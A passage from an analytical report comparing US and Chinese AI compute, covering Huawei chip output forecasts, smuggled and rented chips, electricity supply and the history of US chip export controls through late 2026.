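Nvidia also quotes 50 petaflops for inference, which would make Rubin 25 times as fast as the 950DT. But the 950DT trails much less in memory than in processing. Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is writing its answer, because the chip must read the model's weights repeatedly. Huawei is therefore closer to Nvidia in serving users than in training, where processing speed matters more.

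Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT costs $20,000. At that price, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, the generation before Rubin, but less than a third of the processing power per dollar.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its upcoming system links 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's links 72 in a rack. But any two chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed, whereas data crossing Huawei's system must share connections that may be congested. Epoch AI regards these large systems as Huawei's most competitive product, but expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

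### Forecasts of output from 2026 to 2028

Epoch AI has published the most detailed forecast, in H100-equivalents:

| Year and source of memory | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | 23 million | just under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | nearly 100 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | 11 million | nearly 100 million | about 11% |

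The smuggling case is deliberately extreme, since it would cost over $40 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which matches the number Epoch AI used in its estimate.

Huawei's shortage of memory should ease, but Nvidia's better chips will cancel much of the benefit. Counting only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI splits the difference in output into two parts:

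gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in processing per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much processing power from each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much processing power in total. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in HBM should fall to 11 times, but its lead in processing power per gigabyte should rise to 9 times. Its total would then be about 100 times Huawei's.

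The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, is at least as pessimistic about Huawei. It says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. CFR argues for keeping the export controls, which may give it a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, but its conclusion is close to Epoch AI's.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker than Huawei, plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Chan cites. If those chips match the average computing power of the Cambricon chips in ChinaTalk's count, they would add only about 130,000 H100-equivalents.

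Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of world compute will rise from 11% to about 15% by 2031. If Epoch AI is right about production, that increase would probably require large imports or very fast growth after 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia alone should produce in 2028.

Imports could increase China's computing power sooner than Chinese factories can. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a January 2026 US rule could allow sales of up to a million Nvidia H200 chips to China. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a million of them would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire output for the year.

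### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. The first started with indictments and news investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted toward China. Epoch AI reduced this figure for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, which gave 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each sells, which gave 700,000.

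Nobody knows the true detection rate. Epoch AI's estimate of 25% is based on tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is lower mainly because it assumes that fewer of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newest and most powerful. Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

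Rented chips are even harder to count. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million is uncertain mostly because of a few large data centres in South-East Asia, especially one in the Malaysian state of Johor that ByteDance uses. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is the most that American cloud companies could conceivably be renting to Chinese customers, not an estimate of what they actually rent. American restrictions on such rentals, in force since November 2026, may also have made these figures out of date.

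Chan told VOA that limits on remote access would have a major effect on the large pre-training runs behind flagship models, which implies that Chinese developers train on these rented chips. Triolo said Moonshot and Alibaba depend on overseas data centres more than other Chinese developers do. ChinaTalk doubts that the chips can be used for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such long distances. This is unconvincing because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre, and one of ChinaTalk's readers made a similar objection.

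### Why national totals mislead

No developer has a whole country's chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, but they rent much of it to customers of every kind, in many countries. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent what they need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the main American developers were using in December 2025:

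| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to 6.1 million, less than a third of the world's total. Even so, OpenAI alone was using about as much compute as ChinaTalk finds in all of mainland China, where dozens of companies share it.

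Much of a developer's compute doesn't go into better models. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its chips to serve customers, which left roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. In 2024, most of its research compute went into experiments rather than the final training of models for release. By contrast, ChinaTalk finds that training is the largest single use of compute in China. If so, the two countries may be closer in training compute than in total chips.

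No estimates of similar quality exist for Chinese developers. In 2025, the AI Futures Project put DeepSeek's share of the world's AI compute at 1%. With a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, that would be 200,000, or about a ninth of what OpenAI was using. DeepSeek's share may have fallen since then, because OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold during 2024 and 2025, while the world's total grew about 11-fold.

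## Electricity supply and how far it limits each country

China is far behind the United States in chips, but it generates more than twice as much electricity and added about ten times as much new generating capacity in 2025. For 2027 and 2028, the evidence favours the view that Chinese AI developers have too few chips to use the extra electricity. Some people expect the electricity advantage to become decisive, since chips are useless without power. The evidence is much less clear for the early 2030s.

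### Generation and demand

A gigawatt (GW) measures power at a given moment, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy used over time. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh.

Chinese power stations produced 9,716 TWh in 2025, according to official statistics in Sxcoal's *China Dec power generation edges up 0.1% YoY, NBS* (2026). The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, puts American generation at 4,429 TWh. The Chinese figure leaves out small producers, which helps explain why it is lower than China's consumption of 10,368 TWh, reported in S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026).

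China's generating capacity rose by 16% to 3,890 GW in 2025 (pv magazine India, *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025*, 2026), an increase of about 540 GW. The United States added 53 GW (EIA, *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high*, 2026), including 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

Most of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce much less than their maximum. China's State Council (2026) says that solar and wind make up 47% of the country's capacity but only 22% of its output. But the solar and wind plants that China added in 2025 should produce more than 500 TWh a year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. China would use this electricity even without AI, because its total consumption grew by about 490 TWh that year.

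The best national projections of data centres' electricity use come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its *Energy demand from AI* projects a rise of 240 TWh in the United States and 175 TWh in China between 2024 and 2030. These figures include data centres that do no AI work.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Generation in 2025 | 4,429 TWh | 9,716 TWh |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 53 GW | about 540 GW |
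| Data-centre consumption in 2024 | about 185 TWh | about 105 TWh |
| Projected data-centre consumption in 2030 | about 425 TWh | about 280 TWh |
| 2030 data-centre consumption as a share of 2025 generation | 10% | 3% |

Six years of extra demand from data centres would add 175 TWh to China's electricity consumption. The country's total consumption grows by that much in a little over four months at its 2025 pace, so the extra demand would hardly strain supply. The United States would need about three years to increase its generation by 240 TWh at the pace forecast for 2026 and 2027 in EIA's *Solar power generation drives electricity generation growth over the next two years* (2026).

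### Getting power to a data centre

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, argues in ChinaTalk that China's total generation overstates its advantage because industry uses almost two-thirds of the electricity. This is true, but it doesn't show that data centres would run short of power, since their projected growth is much smaller than the growth of the whole system.

A more practical problem is that much of China's wind and sunshine is in the west, while many of its cities and factories are in the east. China can move up to 370 GW between provinces, partly over 46 ultra-high-voltage lines, and it also puts data centres near the power. S&P Global reports that a Huawei Cloud data centre in Gui'an, a hub in the inland province of Guizhou, used 57% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. Consumption by internet data services across the province rose 95%. These percentages show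 fast growth, but not the hub's size or how much of its work is AI.

Huawei's Horinger data centre has an estimated 170 megawatts of power. Six of the eight buildings at the Abilene campus in Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate project, have a combined 618 megawatts, according to a conversion by Epoch AI cited in Kern (2026), *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. So although China has the larger grid, it does not have the larger AI sites, at least among those that outsiders can identify.

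American data centres cluster together, which strains local grids even when the country as a whole has enough electricity. Nearly half of American capacity is in five regions, according to the IEA. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the agency, found that 19 of the 21 large AI sites it examined under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

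The IEA estimates that a new data centre can be running in two to three years, but new power lines and plants usually take longer. According to Kauf, the waits for grid connections, transformers and gas turbines also last years. Waiting times vary so much by location that a single national figure is of little use. A site beside an existing power station with spare capacity may connect quickly, while one that needs a new transmission line may not get power until long after its buildings are finished.

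Many American developers try to avoid the wait by generating their own electricity from gas. Kauf counts 47 GW of such projects, but satellite images in IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* suggest that only about a fifth have started clearing land or building. A site powered by its own gas plant also needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it consumes, to handle breakdowns and sudden changes in load. Gas turbines are scarce, and orders for them rose 70% in 2025. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but doubts that it is always faster than waiting for a grid connection.

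### The Texas pause

Texas shows how a state can have plenty of energy and still be slow to connect data centres. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's main grid until officials had audited the projects in the queue. The queue held requests for 474 GW from more than 1,800 projects, with about 90% of that power for data centres (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid's record demand, set on 22 July, was 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

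Developers will never build most of these projects. The requests total nearly 505 GW, the average combined output of all US power stations. Thomas Gleeson, who heads the Texas utility commission, said in June that much of the demand would never arrive. Some developers request power at several sites while they decide where to build, and a 2025 state law makes them disclose duplicate requests. Counting the queue as future AI capacity or treating it as proof of a shortage would therefore be a serious mistake.

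The pause also delayed a study of the new power lines that large users would need. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that the pause might not cover sites with their own generators or in the roughly 50 counties outside the main grid. But in September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres too, which threatened projects that would burn gas on site.

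HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reported that the regulator resumed its normal reviews in mid-November. The first permit afterwards appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. She takes office in January 2027. In early December, KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that the grid operator planned to finish its audit by 10 December and present it to regulators a week later.

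When Abbott ordered the pause, he cited missing information about power and water use, not a shortage of electricity. There was also fierce local opposition from both parties, which could limit American AI even if engineers solve every technical problem. The pause probably had little effect on the computing power available in 2026, because it applied to new connections and Abilene was already mostly built.

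### What one gigawatt can run

Newer Nvidia chips do more calculations per unit of electricity than Huawei's. A rough calculation shows what that means for a one-gigawatt site:

chips = site's power ÷ power per chip, including servers, networking and cooling

compute = chips × speed of each chip in H100-equivalents

Nvidia rates its B300 at 1,400 watts. The rest of the server, the networking and the cooling might bring that to 2.2 kilowatts per chip. For Huawei, the number of chips per gigawatt can be scaled up from Epoch AI's estimate that Horinger runs 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts. Converting H100-equivalents into Huawei chips depends on the model, and the table assumes the 910C, which calculates about 80% as fast as an H100.

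| One-gigawatt site | Nvidia B300 | Huawei 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, with its share of the site | 2.2 kW | 1.7 kW |
| Number of chips | about 450,000 | about 600,000 |
| Speed of each chip, in H100-equivalents | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Total compute, in H100-equivalents | 1.1 million | 480,000 |

Huawei's chips would need about 2.3 gigawatts to match the computing power Nvidia's chips deliver with one. The ratio is uncertain because the number of chips at Horinger is an estimate. Rubin should increase Nvidia's advantage.

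China can supply the extra electricity that less efficient chips need. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, which would need less than 2 GW. ChinaTalk counted 1.8 million H100-equivalents in mainland China. Even if all of them were as inefficient as Huawei's 910C, they would need less than 4 GW, or about 0.3% of China's electricity.

Cheap power can therefore make up for inefficient chips, and it lets Chinese companies keep old ones running for longer. It does little to offset the price of chips. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that uses 1.7 kilowatts costs about $1,500 a year to power, while Epoch AI guesses that Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 to buy. Even free electricity would reduce the combined cost of buying the chip and powering it for four years by less than a quarter. Electricity also cannot make up for chips that Huawei is unable to produce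 because it lacks memory or working dies.

### Whether chips or power run out first

Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Ostrovsky that energy is the input to AI in which the United States is least competitive. Ostrovsky adds that China's ready access to energy could become critical if its supply of chips grows, whether through imports or its own production. On this view, chips decide the race only until China can get them, after which the advantage goes to the country that can power more of them. The example of Texas suggests that the United States could struggle to supply that power. American power equipment also depends partly on materials from China, and the IEA says trade restrictions have already affected some of these materials.

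The AI Futures Project takes the opposite view, arguing that developers need energy only once they have chips and that the United States can probably get enough to avoid a serious bottleneck in 2027 and 2028. Qian agrees that chips and memory are what limit China, so extra electricity would not give it a consequential lead even if American developers slowed down.

In 2027 and 2028, chips will very likely limit China before electricity does. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei, using only Chinese memory, will produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Running them all would take about 2 GW, and a million imported H200s would need about 1.5 GW more. In the United States, the Abilene campus will have over 0.8 GW if its last two buildings are like the first six. Filled with B300s, it could run about as much compute as Huawei's forecast output for 2028. China could overtake the United States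 by 2028 only if American power supply fell catastrophically short.

But the AI Futures Project may be too optimistic about American electricity. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would need about 20 GW at the B300's efficiency. Running at full power all year, they would use 175 TWh, nearly twice the average annual growth the IEA expects in global data-centre demand to 2030. The actual increase should be smaller, because some chips will replace older ones, many will run below full power, and Rubin should be more efficient. But Nvidia's forecast output for 2028 is over four times as large, and would need about 30 GW even if its chips did three times as much work per watt. Either the IEA's projection is too low or many chips will have to wait for power.

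A shortage like that could slow American progress without helping China much. The American advantage in usable compute would be smaller than an estimate based on chip sales, but Chinese developers would still lack the chips to use China's surplus electricity. The IEA expects the worldwide shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027, so chip production may fall below these forecasts before electricity becomes the limit.

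The argument that electricity will decide who leads is much more plausible for the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project thinks China could be making significant numbers of its own chips by then if export controls remain poorly enforced. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At Horinger's efficiency, these would need 25 to 38 GW, or up to 330 TWh a year, which is still less than the growth in China's electricity consumption in 2025 alone. To match that computing power with B300s, the United States would need 11 to 16 GW of new data centres in a single year, or less with newer chips. If local opposition and slow grid connections kept it well below that, it could lose its lead for lack of electricity.

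The United States also has time to prevent this. Turbines ordered and power lines approved in 2027 could be working by the early 2030s, and the IEA thinks current investment may allow data-centre demand to grow faster after 2030. Expanding the grid takes money, equipment and political consent, but American engineers already know how to do it. China faces a harder technical problem because it must learn to make advanced chips without the best machines. China's electricity supply will matter most if it solves that problem before the United States can connect enough new data centres.

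## Export controls: what happened to the gap when the rules changed

Since 2022 the United States has tightened its chip controls on China five times and loosened them twice, but the effect of any single change can't be seen in the test results. China's lag even shrank after the first two rules. A rough calculation based on computing power suggests that the controls were adding two to five months to the lag by 2025. The newest rule, which restricts renting chips outside China, could add nearly as much again if the US government enforces it strictly.

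### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad rule in October 2022. *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists the rule's targets as advanced chips, supercomputers and advanced chip manufacturing. A chip needed a licence only if it combined fast processing with fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which processed as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links.

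Chinese developers could buy these chips legally for about a year. DeepSeek says it trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and it then built R1 on V3. So the Chinese model that came closest to the American frontier relied on chips sold through a loophole in the 2022 rule.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed, and set limits on two other quantities:

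total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of calculations per second × bits in each number

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), the main limit covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so that buyers can't replace one banned chip with several small ones. A lower band of controls covers weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for most and 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2.

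Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just under these limits. It does 148 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, and its density is about 2.9. The H20 could have such fast memory because the rule did not limit memory speed.

The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies abroad. Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is (Mondaq, *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing*, 2026). A Chinese developer could no longer fill its own data centre in Malaysia with H100s, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian company. Such rentals became one of the largest sources of Chinese computing power.

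The lag fell from over a year to a few months in 2024, when it should have grown if controls worked at once. This is weak evidence against the controls. The models of 2024 could still run on chips bought in 2023, and the lag had been so long partly because GPT-4 stayed unbeaten for a year. The average lag then rose by more than a month between 2025 and 2026, which is roughly when a shortage dating from late 2023 ought to show. But the rise depends on a handful of releases, so it is also weak evidence for the controls.

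### Memory and the delay before a rule bites

The December 2024 package targeted China's own chip production. BIS added over 140 names to the Entity List, its register of organisations that nobody may supply with US-controlled goods without a licence (Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*). It also restricted more chipmaking equipment, including some made outside the United States, and controlled high-bandwidth memory for the first time. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying Chinese AI and impairing the growth of a Chinese chip industry.

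Chinese firms anticipated the memory controls and built up a stockpile, which Epoch AI expects to last until 2026, two years after the rule. The shortage shows up in Huawei's output only once that stockpile runs out.

Delays of this length are normal. A company that loses access to new chips keeps its old ones, which remain useful for years. If it gets new chips, it needs months to install them, weeks or months for a training run, and more time for post-training. Any effect on released models will therefore usually arrive a year or more after the rule, and by then BIS has often issued another one. This makes a chart of the lag marked with the dates of the rules close to useless for judging whether a rule caused a change in the lag.

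### The H20 ban and the H200 offer

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence for it, and in July it reversed course. The ban is unlikely to explain why no Chinese model set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between DeepSeek-R1 in January and Qwen3-235B-Thinking in late July. That period began three months before the ban, and a three-month interruption in deliveries could hardly have affected models already in training. The H20 is also better suited to serving users than to training.

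The reversal was equally uninformative. Chinese authorities began discouraging companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns, so American permission to sell it didn't automatically lead to purchases.

A much larger loosening followed on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with six to seven times the processing power of the H20. On 13 January 2026, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. BIS's rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), caps a product's sales to China at half its sales in the United States. Exporters must also have the chips tested in the United States and show that American customers won't face shortages.

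Licensing records show that "case by case" review could allow large exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. These chips have about as much computing power as Huawei's entire forecast output for 2026, and would have increased the stock of computing power in mainland China by roughly half.

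None of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July, sales were still minimal and Beijing was again discouraging purchases. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped selling the H200 to China. It did earn $2.4 billion from weaker chips in the region between August and October, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The H200 decision would have been the best test so far of what happens when the controls loosen, if the chips had arrived. The episode still suggests that Beijing is willing to give up some computing power now to protect the market for Chinese chips. The controls may therefore be reducing China's computing power by less than some analysts think, because those analysts assume that without controls Chinese companies would buy as many Nvidia chips as they could afford.

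### Smuggling cases

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third of the compute in China, which implies large-scale evasion of the export controls, though individual cases are much harder to establish.

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer. The US government has investigated it since 2024 for possible breaches of the controls. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Press reports put the deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed at $12 billion. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that some of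 the chips may have gone to China.

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS does not claim in the rule that any diversion took place. The investigation and the listing are established, but the smuggling is still an allegation. Megaspeed says it obeys US export rules. Alibaba, which owns one of the seven companies, says that the listing was a mistake and that the subsidiary never diverted controlled chips (Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*).

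The evidence about DeepSeek is weaker. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Nvidia called that kind of smuggling far-fetched. If the report is true, DeepSeek's later models are less useful as evidence of what China can do with the chips it may legally buy.

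Moonshot's case is different because renting was generally lawful. The same site reported in November 2026 that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Moonshot declined to comment. Such a deal wouldn't necessarily have broken the older rules, which already required a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A smaller tenant didn't need one.

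### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network was not an export because the customer received no hardware or software, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)). That opinion predates modern AI, but it allowed Chinese companies to rent chips they couldn't import.

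The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to restrict the spread of chips by sorting countries into tiers and setting quotas. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Instead, it warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military use (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). The warning did not restrict ordinary commercial training.

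The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP.

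The usual translation of this threshold is about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). The arithmetic is simple:

TPP of one H100 = 990 trillion calculations per second × 16 bits ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which process as fast as H100s, to train V3 in about 57 days. With 750, it would have taken about five months. A Chinese company can therefore stay below the threshold and still run experiments, adapt existing models or slowly train something like the best Chinese model of 2024, but it can't plausibly train a rival to the frontier models of 2027. For small orders, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, so the Trump administration's rule is stricter on this point than the one it replaced.

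Splitting a large contract between several data centres doesn't avoid the threshold if they share work, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" sites. Unlinked sites are of little use for a single training run, though a company could use them to serve customers. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad observes in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that it is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. Counting them together would be far stricter for a large cloud provider with many small Chinese clients.

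The rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank videos or products.

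BIS now also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries where shipments now require such licences. In the five new countries, recipients with an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The limit on Chinese customers still applies to them, so an American cloud company can build in Malaysia but can't rent a large cluster there to Moonshot without permission.

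The rule covers chips already in place. The National Law Review (2026) explains that existing data centres must get a licence within 90 days to keep providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. In guidance of 1 December, BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027. AnJie Broad stresses that operators must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it.

How restrictive the rule will be depends mostly on two things that nobody outside the government can yet judge. One is how BIS will decide applications. It promises to review them case by case, the same phrase it used in January before approving hundreds of thousands of chips for China. The wording alone therefore doesn't imply refusal, though the politics have changed considerably since then.

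The rule may also exceed BIS's authority. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its powers to cloud computing, but Congress never passed it. WilmerHale concludes that the legal basis for parts of the rule is unclear. A data-centre operator might challenge the rule in court, although many depend on future Nvidia deliveries and may prefer to comply.

Nvidia has already responded by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe instead. European data centres don't face the additional licence requirement for new chips, although Moonshot would still legally be subject to the limit on Chinese customers, which applies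 worldwide.

### Delayed models at Z.ai and Moonshot

A late-November Reuters report in The Business Times gives the first evidence of how the new rule might affect particular models. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, and the rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. If it loses all its overseas computing power, it expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more and Kimi K4 to arrive around the middle of 2027.

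All of this comes from people who spoke anonymously. Two of them confirmed that GLM-5.5 was late, but the reasons, the new date and the forecast for Moonshot come from one person. Sources inside a company that wants looser rules, or more sympathy from Beijing, may also have reason to exaggerate the damage. Neither company responded to Reuters. Moonshot publicly released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026.

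The rule can't have caused the delay so far. GLM-5.5 was still in training in the month it was due, the rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published its report, and existing data centres had until February to get licences. One of the sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective defences against distillation. A chip shortage that began earlier or ordinary technical problems could also have contributed.

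Chan separates the two pressures by the stage of training they affect. He told VOA that obstacles to distillation mainly affect post-training, and therefore the smaller updates that companies release between flagships. Losing overseas chips should take longer to have a visible effect, because those chips matter most for pre-training the flagships. GLM-5.5 does not fit this pattern well, because it is a flagship and distillation defences reportedly delayed it before the chip rule could. Z.ai may have used the outputs of American models earlier in training, or the source may have known only some of the reasons for the delay.

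A comparison between companies would be more informative than the national average. Triolo considers Moonshot and Alibaba the developers most dependent on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If the November rule matters more, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind DeepSeek and Z.ai during 2027. If defences against distillation matter more, the companies that relied most on the outputs of American models should lose ground, wherever their chips are. The comparison won't be perfect, since Moonshot is exposed to both pressures.

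The effect on that average is easy to overestimate. Because the lag grows between releases, a country that relied on one developer would have:

average lag = lag on release day + half the interval between releases

If the time between releases grew from six months to 12, the average lag would rise by three months even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before. If Kimi K4 came out in July 2027 with only the ability it would have had in January, the lag on release day would also be six months longer. But China has several strong developers: Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all set Chinese records in the first half of 2026, and DeepSeek had done so in December 2025. A delay at Moonshot would increase the national lag only to the extent that its Chinese rivals didn't release comparable models in the meantime.

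### Bills before Congress

Congress may soon go further. By early December its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. None was yet law. The agreement followed a scandal over Nvidia. US officials reportedly suspected that a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this.

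The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues say the ban in the updated version is permanent. The White House added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If those provisions survive, they would probably settle much of the doubt about BIS's authority.

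The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some means of tracking their location or a system for monitoring inventory. It targets smuggling, as does the November rule's licence requirement for five countries where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Nvidia and other companies had called location tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's location software.

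Under the Match Act, US officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over controls on chipmaking tools, then impose controls on those countries' companies if necessary. An earlier version would have banned the companies from maintaining restricted machines already in China, but the current one lets them apply for permission. ASML still expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so Chinese factories could lose a great deal if the allies agreed.

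### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

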